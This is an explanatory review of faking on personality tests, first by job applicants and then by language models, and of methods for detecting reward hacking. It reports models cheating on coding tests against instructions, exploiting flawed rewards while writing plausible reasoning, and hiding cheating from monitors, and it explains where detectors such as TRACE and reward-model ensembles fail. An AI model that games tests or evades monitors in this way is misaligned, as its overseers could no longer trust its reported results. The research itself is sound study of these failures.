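The first row resembles an experiment with equal numbers of fakers and honest participants, as in the study by Roma and colleagues. The second uses the same 30% as the lie-scale example. The third would apply if an employer cared only about flagrant cases, like the retailer's applicants who marked only 1s and 5s, and if the check were equally good at catching those. More than four in five accusations would then be false. The check would classify 79% of all applicants correctly, compared with 94% if it flagged nobody.

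The true rate of faking among applicants is uncertain and depends largely on whether one embellished answer is enough to count someone as a faker. *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives* cites a survey in which up to 63% of applicants admitted to faking. In the German police data, about two thirds of applicants gave at least one answer that the model classed as edited or purely faked.

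### Coached and practised fakers

Coaching can change response times in ways that are hard to predict. In *Detecting dissimulation on the PAI*, Dunsmoir (1995) coached some participants to fake a perfect personality on a clinical questionnaire and gave them incentives to avoid detection. Dunsmoir expected them to be slower than honest participants, but the differences went the other way. This is some evidence against the idea that trying to avoid detection slows fakers down.

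In *The effects of symptom and test validity scale information*, Chin gave the same questionnaire to 105 students, some of whom were faking mental illness. Telling fakers about a scale designed to catch them significantly changed their response times on two scales, so a response-time cut-off based on uncoached fakers could work badly on coached ones. Most of Chin's predictions failed, and on one scale the honest students were slower than the fakers.

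If the fakers in the experiment by Roma and colleagues were slow at first because they were learning a role, applicants who had rehearsed at home might also lose most of that delay. A coach could tell applicants that the computer is timing them. Research on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words into categories, shows that people can control their speed at least to some extent. Cvencek (2010) reports an experiment in which participants faked the test by deliberately slowing down. A statistical index caught roughly three quarters of them, but it relied on comparing different parts of that particular test.

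### Tests that leave little time to fake

Test designers can also try to prevent faking by making people answer quickly. If faking takes extra thought, a strict time limit should make it harder. Meade, Pappalardo and colleagues (2020) developed two personality tests on this principle in *Rapid Response Measurement*. Items appear on a screen in rapid succession, and the test-taker quickly chooses between two answers for each.

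When the researchers told people to fake, they found this format significantly harder to fake than an ordinary questionnaire. Scores were adequately reliable and agreed acceptably with those from conventional questionnaires, and scores on the second test were related to several aspects of job performance. According to NC State, Meade's university, Meade has launched a company to sell the method to employers. More basically, it is uncertain whether the speed protects the test, because the new format also differs from an ordinary questionnaire in having only two possible answers. A fair trial would give people the same items with and without time pressure.

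Experiments that changed only the time pressure are less encouraging. *Rushing to appear virtuous* (2019) randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer a measure of social desirability either quickly or slowly, and the quick group gave more flattering answers. In the study by Roma and colleagues, time pressure also raised fakers' lie-scale scores by 6.3 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, but hardly changed honest participants' scores. Time pressure may therefore make fakers easier to detect but also make them fake more.

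Another experiment, with 192 people in a faking scenario, found that a time limit had no significant effect on personality scores, while coaching raised them by an average of 0.76 standard deviations. Coached participants scored only 0.06 higher on a lie scale, so the scale barely reflected the increase in their personality scores.

These results fit the first account of faking better than the second. People can quickly judge how good a statement sounds, whereas recalling an honest answer takes time. A very short time limit might stop people from faking, but it may also stop them from answering properly. In Christine Lambert's thesis, a limit meant to overload fakers seems to have made people answer at random. Random answers would reduce the difference between honest and faked scores, so a test could appear to resist faking when it had stopped measuring personality.

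## Forced choice, warnings and effort checks applied to language models

Language models can fill in personality questionnaires and can exploit the tests that score their work, so researchers have tried versions of the countermeasures used with people on them. These include matched forced-choice questionnaires, instructions not to cheat, and a check on how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. Some job applicants also let chatbots answer for them, so test designers now have to deal with faked answers that draw on more knowledge of the questionnaires than most people have.

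### A matched questionnaire for nine models

Researchers give models personality questionnaires to describe how they tend to respond, but the results are misleading if a model favours answers that make it look good. To prevent this, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a forced-choice questionnaire with statements matched for desirability. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 98 statements from 1 to 9 for how desirable they would be in an adult, 30 times each, and averaged the ratings. These ratings seem to reflect what people find desirable, since on a sample of 100 trait adjectives each model's ratings correlated 0.95 with human ones.

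A computer program then chose 30 pairs of statements, each covering two different traits. It first made the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible, then reduced the total difference across pairs. For example, it paired "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily", which both had a desirability of 8.07. The largest difference in any pair was 0.18 points, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter rule of Huber and colleagues had allowed 0.10 on that scale.

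Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented people. A short description set each person's level on all five broad traits, so the researchers knew what the honest scores should be, which studies of human applicants almost never do. For every person, a model answered the same 60 statements one at a time and in pairs, once honestly and once to make a really good impression. The researchers scored the pairs with a Thurstonian model and measured faking as

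d_z = average rise in score / standard deviation of the rises

The d used for human applicants divides the average change in scores by the standard deviation of the scores, whereas d_z divides it by the standard deviation of the changes. If faking raises scores by 0.4 on average, and the standard deviation is 0.2 for the changes and 1 for the scores, then d_z is 2 and d is 0.4. The two measures are therefore not directly comparable.

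With single statements, all nine models shifted towards the desirable end on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The other 41 may not be zero, because with 50 invented people and a correction for multiple comparisons, a shift needs a d_z of roughly 0.5 to reach significance. Some models still faked noticeably, and larger models were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones.

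Part of the improvement may also arise because choosing between matched, equally desirable statements reveals little about the overall level of someone's traits, as with human applicants. The scores therefore hardly change when a model raises all five traits together, but they also barely distinguish an invented person who is better than average on all five from an average one.

This may help explain a drawback of the format. When Okada and colleagues correlated the estimated scores with the levels they had assigned, matched pairs usually recovered the assigned profiles less well than single statements did, though most correlations stayed at 0.50 or above, which the researchers consider acceptable. The comparison is a little unfair to matched pairs, because 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 choices. A more important limit is that the researchers compared recovery using the honest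 answers. Evaluators most need to know which format would rank the invented people better when a model is faking, and that remains unclear.

Language models can fake their answers even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. One prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Others described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre or an evaluation for a court. These job and court prompts did not ask for flattering answers, but most models gave themselves lower scores on the three traits. The job setting generally had a larger effect than the court setting, and the shifts were clearest for manipulativeness and narcissism.

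Single-statement scores from models have another weakness, unrelated to faking. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Average ratings of these two kinds of statement correlated −0.82 across 20,993 people, but +0.68 across models. Models differed mainly in how far their ratings leaned towards one end of the scale, regardless of what the statement was about. This tendency accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

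A constant bias of this kind should largely cancel out when researchers compare a model's honest and faked answers, as Okada and colleagues did. But it can still make a single-statement profile wrong, even when nothing encourages the model to look good.

### Applicants who answer with a chatbot

An applicant can paste a job description and a questionnaire into a chatbot and ask for the ideal answers. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) compared four chatbots with students on two personality tests: a single-statement test and a forced-choice test, which people find harder to fake. GPT-4 did best, on average outscoring 99.6% of the students on the single-statement test and 91.8% on the forced-choice test. If the students' scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 was about 2.7 standard deviations above the average student on the first test and 1.4 on the second, so forced choice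 removed about half of its lead. But an employer hiring the top tenth of applicants would still have picked GPT-4 on either test. Most of the other chatbots had more trouble with the forced-choice test.

A follow-up used longer phrases and had test-takers mark the one most like them and the one least like them. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from Hogrefe, which publishes such tests, reports that this format was especially hard for both people and chatbots to fake. The chatbots also did worse on less commonly discussed traits, such as integrity.

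*Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports a less alarming result. The study compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT, and without coaching ChatGPT did not consistently beat the humans. Working adults may be better than students at guessing what employers want. The study also tested two ways to catch fakers, a lie scale and a questionnaire about things that do not exist. Coaching barely changed lie-scale scores for either group, but it made ChatGPT claim less knowledge of nonexistent things. Hogrefe reports that ChatGPT then no longer differed meaningfully from the human fakers on this measure. One sentence of advice in a prompt, which applicants can copy from one another, could thus be enough to weaken a detection method.

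GPT-4 is several generations old, and there is little evidence on how much current models can help an applicant. In the experiment by Okada and colleagues, matched pairs stopped most of the faking by newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but those models only had to make a good general impression, which matching is designed to prevent. A chatbot with a job description can work out which traits the employer wants and pick the statements about those traits, just as a coached army recruit could on AIM. The near-perfect desirability ratings in the same experiment suggest that newer models could do this easily.

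Chatbots also threaten the one benefit that faking may have for employers. Huber and colleagues suggested that faked single-statement scores still predict performance because faking well requires understanding what makes a good employee. If a chatbot supplies that understanding, a high score no longer shows that the applicant has it. Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29% to 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI in recruitment assessments. If only some applicants use it, their ranking would partly reflect who used it.

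Phillips and Robie suggest time limits and locked-down browsers. A time limit makes more sense against people who use a language model than against those who fake unaided, because copying items into another window takes time even when judging them does not. Testing software can also record pauses and switches between browser tabs. But AI agents can now operate a browser themselves, and Hogrefe points out that they may leave different traces.

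### Telling a model not to cheat

Coding tasks are a convenient way to study whether instructions prevent cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from two existing collections and altered the tests to contradict the written description. The description might imply that the right result is 2, while a test requires 3. A program that follows the description must fail, so a model can pass only by cheating, and researchers can identify cheating without judging the model's intentions.

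Even the loosest instructions told the models not to modify the tests. The strictest also told them not to fit the program to the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if the tests were flawed. The table shows how often models cheated. The last column covers runs in which the researchers also let the model end the task by flagging it for a human.

| Model and tasks | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with option to flag |
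|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short programs | 92% | 1% | |
| o3, short programs | over 85% | 33% | |
| GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, large projects | | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, large projects | 55% | 50% | much smaller effect |

The loosest wording also asked the model to pass all the tests, so some of the 92% cheating rate may reflect the model following one of two conflicting instructions. This cannot be the main explanation, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated over 85% of the time without that request.

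The strict instructions worked very well for GPT-5 on short programs and did not significantly reduce performance on unaltered tasks, but they had little effect on large projects. One possible reason is that the instructions told the model to stop, but the set-up kept it going for a fixed number of turns and reported each failure back to it. The OpenAI models cheated far less once they had a real way to stop. An instruction may work better when the model can obey it and still finish the job.

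Changing the test environment can reduce cheating more than changing the wording of the prompt. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and prevented some kinds of cheating but not others.

Results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, are more discouraging. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the cheating rates METR found in 2025 with different additions to a prompt:

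- No addition: 80%
- "Please do not cheat": 80%
- "Please do not reward hack": 70%
- A request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended: 95%
- An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to avoid shortcuts: 70%

A rate of 95% requires at least 20 runs. If METR did not do many more than that, the differences, including the surprising rise to 95%, could easily be due to chance. The figures do show that none of these additions came close to solving the problem. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, which reports a separate set of tests, also found that o3 often exploited its tasks even when the prompt told it not to.

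Rogero also reports that in early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding benchmark. Some models cheated even though their reasoning mentioned the instructions not to, so misunderstanding cannot explain every failure.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found the same overall pattern in 2026, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception, but more capable models cheated less on SpecBench, a test of coding agents on long tasks. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of an instruction, but they suggest that results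 for o3 or GPT-5 are a poor guide to how a newer model will behave.

Warnings to job applicants work by making them believe they will get caught. These instructions to models contained no threat and mainly clarified what the user wanted. That should help most when a model would otherwise misread the task, and least when training has rewarded it for passing tests by any means.

Some developers have tried the opposite instruction during training, telling the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to reduce wider misbehaviour rather than stop the exploitation itself. Anthropic had found that models which learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. If a model has permission to cheat, it is at least following its instructions when it does so. Rogero reports that the method reduced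 the wider misbehaviour more successfully than others, but that researchers have since found gaps in it and do not fully understand why it works.

### TRACE: measuring how early the reward is available

Instructions can also fail when training rewards the behavior they forbid. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes models that were told to solve problems without cheating but trained in an environment with a flaw that rewarded cheating. The models learned to exploit the flaw, often while writing reasoning that looked sensible. The study therefore tested a way to detect exploits without assuming that the written reasoning is truthful.

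The method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the problem. The length of the reasoning doesn't reveal this, because a model can pad a shortcut with pages of unnecessary steps. TRACE instead measures how early in its reasoning the model could already have earned the reward:

1. Take the model's complete reasoning for one problem.
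2. Cut it off at increasing lengths, such as 25%, 50% and 75%.
3. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics problems, the researchers drew five answers at each cut.
4. Record the average reward at each cut.
5. Plot the reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

The area is near 1 if the model can earn the reward with almost none of its reasoning and near 0 if it needs nearly all of it. The researchers use the model's average area before training as the threshold. An untrained model mostly succeeds on easy problems, which need little reasoning. If a trained model succeeds on harder problems with even less reasoning, it has probably found a shortcut.

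In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.35.

| Share of reasoning kept | Honest solution | Leaked answer | Honest, but easy to guess | Leaked clue that takes work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.275 | 0.900 | 0.775 | 0.325 |

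For the leaked answer, the average rewards over the four quarters are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.9. TRACE classifies the first two columns correctly. It wrongly flags the third, where the model could guess the answer without cheating, and misses the fourth, where using the clue takes almost as much reasoning as solving the problem.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and Llama models that they had trained with deliberate flaws in the prompts or the scoring. The flawed prompts leaked the solution, and the flawed scoring accepted certain wrong answers. To identify exploits, they replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one, or scored the response again without the flaw, and checked whether the response still succeeded.

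They compared TRACE with monitors, which are other language models that read the reasoning and look for signs of cheating. The comparison used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged responses that really are exploits (precision) with the share of exploits flagged (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across the main tests, TRACE outperformed a 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in coding. On a small Qwen model trained on leaked solutions, TRACE scored almost 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor, and 0.6 in coding, where the monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when the flaw affected only part of the training data, which is closer to what a developer would face. Neither reasoning length nor KL divergence separated the cheating models from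 the honest ones.

These scores would be lower where exploits are rare, for the same reason that most accusations of faking are false when few applicants fake. Suppose a check catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses. If half of all responses are exploits, F1 is 0.90. If only 5% are exploits, F1 falls to 0.47 because about two thirds of the flagged responses are honest.

TRACE should fail when an exploit takes as much reasoning as the task, but monitors may do better in that case. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer so that the model had to calculate it in up to three steps. Models took longer to learn the exploit but eventually earned almost full reward. The largest monitor caught this cheating better than simple copying, because the calculation appeared in the written reasoning. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) similarly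 reports that when a model needed its reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. A developer could therefore use TRACE for easy exploits and a monitor for hard ones, although an exploit of medium difficulty might escape both.

Multiple-choice questions cause problems for TRACE because a model can often guess the answer early. Some models also keep reasoning after reaching the answer, which raises the area even for honest solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this habit by comparing the trained and untrained models on questions known to have no flaw. If the untrained model already cheats, the threshold starts too high and TRACE will miss later exploits. In one coding experiment, the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning, so neither TRACE nor the monitor had any reasoning to analyze.

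The most tempting use of TRACE, subtracting its score from the reward so that training discourages shortcuts, may also be the least safe. Earlier research found that models trained against a monitor learned to hide their cheating from it, and Wang and colleagues expect the same here, though they did not test it. A model could learn to produce the exploited answer only after its full reasoning, and its curve would then look like an honest model's.

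## Reward-model ensembles

In an ensemble, several reward models score each answer, and training uses a combination of their scores, usually the average. A policy then gains less from one model's mistake if the other models do not share it. In the invented example below, five reward models score three answers to the same question.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
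|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Off the topic | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Long, vague list | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training against Model 1 alone would favour the off-topic answer. Averaging the five models' scores prevents this, because the other four give that answer a low score. But all five overrate the list, so it still has the highest average. An ensemble therefore helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

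### Why the same data produces different reward models

Several scoring rules usually fit the same preference data equally well. Suppose the better summary in most training pairs is both longer and more specific. One reward model may learn to score length and another to score specific detail, and both will pick the better summary in new pairs of the same kind. But they will disagree about a long summary with no specific detail, and a policy may start to write such summaries during training.

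Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this disagreement on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles accurately. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and size.

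The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They diverged more when choosing among many candidates. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy and 1.68 when scored by models from other copies, so about a quarter of the gain did not carry over to models from other copies. Two models from different copies picked the same summary only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two from the same copy. Training a policy with reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

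### How much error averaging removes

Suppose n reward models have errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two models correlate at r. The error of their average then has a variance of

single-model variance × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging reduces only the error specific to each model. The table shows how much of the single-model variance remains.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
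| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% | 62% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

At r = 0.6, going from five members to twenty removes only another 6 points, whereas lowering the correlation to 0.3 with five members removes 24. Dividing 1 by the remaining share gives the equivalent number of independent models, which is about 1.5 for five members at r = 0.6.

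### Reranking and reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tune ensemble all started from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretrain ensemble started from a different one. The researchers combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

Using the median or minimum of the models' scores required a change to how the reward models were trained. The Bradley-Terry scale has no natural zero, so one model might score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others, and its score would then always be the minimum. The researchers prevented this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

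They first used the ensembles for best-of-n sampling. They then used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the chosen answer was better than one from the original policy. The table gives these win rates for ensembles that averaged their members' scores, with 64 candidates for each summary and 32 for each reply.

| | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
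| Reddit summaries, 770 million parameters | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Where the ensemble members came from mattered more than how the researchers combined their scores. For the largest pretrain ensembles on Reddit summaries, the four rules for combining scores gave win rates between 88.3% and 90.0%, and the mean gave the highest. The gains look more modest when compared with training one bigger model. Five models of 770 million parameters each, 3.9 billion in total, did about as well as a single model of 3 billion, slightly worse on summaries and slightly better on replies.

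Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n sampling does. The next table gives the larger model's average score for Reddit summaries after training with three KL penalties, from strongest (λ = 0.1) to weakest (λ = 0.01).

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Pretrain ensemble, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
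| Single model, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With 770 million parameters, loosening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 caused overoptimisation under a single reward model or a fine-tune ensemble, making summaries worse, but still improved summaries under a pretrain ensemble. With the smallest models, summaries got worse at the loosest setting even under the pretrain ensemble, though much less than under a single reward model.

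The judge in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could miss the same flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, to compare answers. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles but showed more overoptimisation. These findings are less encouraging than those of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which tested worst-case and variance-penalised scoring against a gold reward model.

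### Exploits that every member rewarded

The researchers also read the policies' answers and found five habits that pretrain ensembles had failed to prevent.

- Helpful replies turned into lists. About half of the replies had this format after training against the ensemble, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
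- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

The last two tendencies may explain why ensembles helped least with news summaries, where the pretraining seed also made little difference. Each reward model gave high scores to short, unspecific text, so the policy could easily raise its score in the same way whichever models it trained against.

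The lists are more puzzling, because they were about equally common among the replies people preferred and those they rejected. The reward models had apparently all generalized to unfamiliar answers in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all be wrong in the same way about examples far from their training data, which are the examples a policy produces when it moves far from its starting point.

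Before Eisenstein and colleagues' work, Gleave and Irving reported negative results with reward-model ensembles in 2022. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them shared a pretrained model. The advantage of pretrain ensembles over fine-tune ensembles fits that explanation. Later work has mostly confirmed that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. But the models in *Helping or Herding?* were tiny by current standards, and the ensemble members differed only in their random seeds. Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation ensembles need or to make their members more different.

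### Cheaper designs

A five-member ensemble keeps five models in memory and scores every answer five times, and pretraining the members separately takes far more compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design in which the members share one model, the backbone, and differ only in a small final layer that turns its output into a score. In initial experiments, this design limited overoptimisation as well as a full ensemble did, with less memory and training compute. But the final layers all use the same backbone output, so they cannot correct for anything the backbone misses.

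In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and the exact starting point, and then averaged each parameter across them to produce one model. The merged model takes no more computation to run than a single reward model. A policy trained against it won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, according to an automated judge. Merging more models, up to ten, delayed the collapse of the trusted reward but did not prevent it.

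Merging reward models by averaging their parameters also has an advantage over averaging their scores when some preference labels are wrong. Each model memorises the mislabelled pairs in its own way, so merging weakens the memorised errors while keeping what the models have in common. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging scores kept these errors.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, start from a single model instead. They copy some of its layers eight times, train the copies to specialize in different kinds of input, and merge them back into one model. They used a 1.1-billion-parameter language model to compare the computing resources needed for this design and for a four-member ensemble.

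| | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Four-member ensemble | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Merged specialists | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

Policies trained against the merged model also reached a higher gold reward than those trained against the ensembles, although that reward still declined after its peak. In direct comparisons, the difference was small. The policy from the best version of the merged model won 22.0% of comparisons with the policy from a mean-scoring ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy from another version lost more often than it won. The single reward model was a weak baseline, since it picked the more helpful of two answers only 44.6% of the time on one test, which is below chance.

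Merging reward models by averaging their parameters works only if the models share their pretraining, because otherwise the average is usually not a working model. Merging therefore rules out differences in pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Members from different model families

Developers can now vary the pretraining within an ensemble without paying for it, by building reward models on open language models from several companies. This should remove some shared flaws. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love". A Llama-based model preferred "Freedom", even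 though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers traced such leanings to the pretrained models and, when they trained their own reward models, found the leanings surprisingly durable. Five reward models built on Llama would therefore probably all share the Llama leaning, even if they were fine-tuned with different seeds.

But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. By the variance formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared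 with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more than the best single judge (71.8%), and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A test in which the models chose between two answers, which is closer to what reward models do, gave a similar equivalent of 2.0 independent judges.

Kohli used a fixed set of items, so no model was being trained in a way that could exploit the judges' common mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes training that could exploit an evaluator's mistakes. A small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics and rewarded according to how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. At first the model acted as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over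 90%, but after much longer training its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then, its solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators were general language models rather than reward models trained on preferences, so a trained ensemble might resist exploitation for longer. Still, the experiment is evidence that different pretraining is not enough by itself to prevent exploitation.

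### What the 2026 theory predicts

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze how the size of an ensemble affects a policy's gold reward. They treat the ensemble's members as independent draws from a distribution, such as repeated training runs, with scores within fixed limits. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy under the KL penalty. As the number of members n increases, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained against the average of infinitely many members. The bound on the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 5 members to 20 halves it.

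If the members are unbiased, meaning that the average of infinitely many runs equals the gold reward, a large enough ensemble is as good as the gold reward. However, the bound can start very high because, in the worst case, it includes a factor of exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score. With M = 1, this factor is about 7 when λ = 1 and nearly 5 billion when λ = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees little for a developer who uses a weak penalty and five reward models.

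In practice, the members are probably biased. If every run overrates lists by one point, averaging any number of runs leaves that error unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the policy then makes a list about 7.4 times as likely relative to an equally good answer in another format. The runs are independent, but their errors in the variance formula still correlate because they share the same bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles. The five habits found by Eisenstein and colleagues are direct evidence that the assumption of unbiased members fails even when members have different pretraining seeds.

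Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead ask how much harm a limited search can do. They consider best-of-n sampling from K candidates, using an ensemble's average score. If v is the variance of the error in that average, the true quality of the chosen answer falls short of the best candidate by no more than

2√(2v log K)

on average. The result assumes that all members score on a common scale, that their errors average out to zero across the possible answers to a prompt, and that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v.

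Because an ensemble lowers v, it can search more candidates at the same risk. Five members with independent errors could choose among 32⁵, or about 34 million, candidates before the bound reached its level for a single reward model choosing among 32. At r = 0.6, they could choose among only about 160. The bound is only an upper limit, and it does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model. Training then favours answers that the ensemble overrates, so the errors in the policy's answers no longer average out to zero.

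Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate solutions per problem from a very weak language model. Averaging the scores of five reward models clearly reduced how much they overstated the quality of the chosen solution. The ensemble picked a correct solution for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a typical single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), although about 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the candidates. As with forced-choice questionnaires, the reduction in inflation was much easier to see than any improvement in the ranking. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the plain mean.

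In a separate test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between their errors. This may overstate how much they had in common, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake in that model looks like a mistake shared by all four.

The same work shows why an ensemble cannot detect its own shared errors. Disagreement between members reflects only the errors they don't share. If all five members score lists one point higher than other answers, the scores cannot show whether lists really are better or every member is wrong. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, though perhaps not much. Adding three evaluators had not stopped accuracy from collapsing in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, but it fell only slightly when they went back to a single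 evaluator and gave it the correct answers to just 1% of the training problems.

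## Penalties for reward uncertainty

When the reward models in an ensemble give an answer different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong, but the average doesn't reflect this disagreement. Developers can deduct points from answers with uncertain scores, much as an employer might subtract part of a lie-scale score from an applicant's other scores. The policy then gains little from an answer that only one or two reward models overrate.

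### Three rules for combining scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules in 2023:

- Mean scoring uses the average of the members' scores.
- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so one low score is enough to sink an answer.
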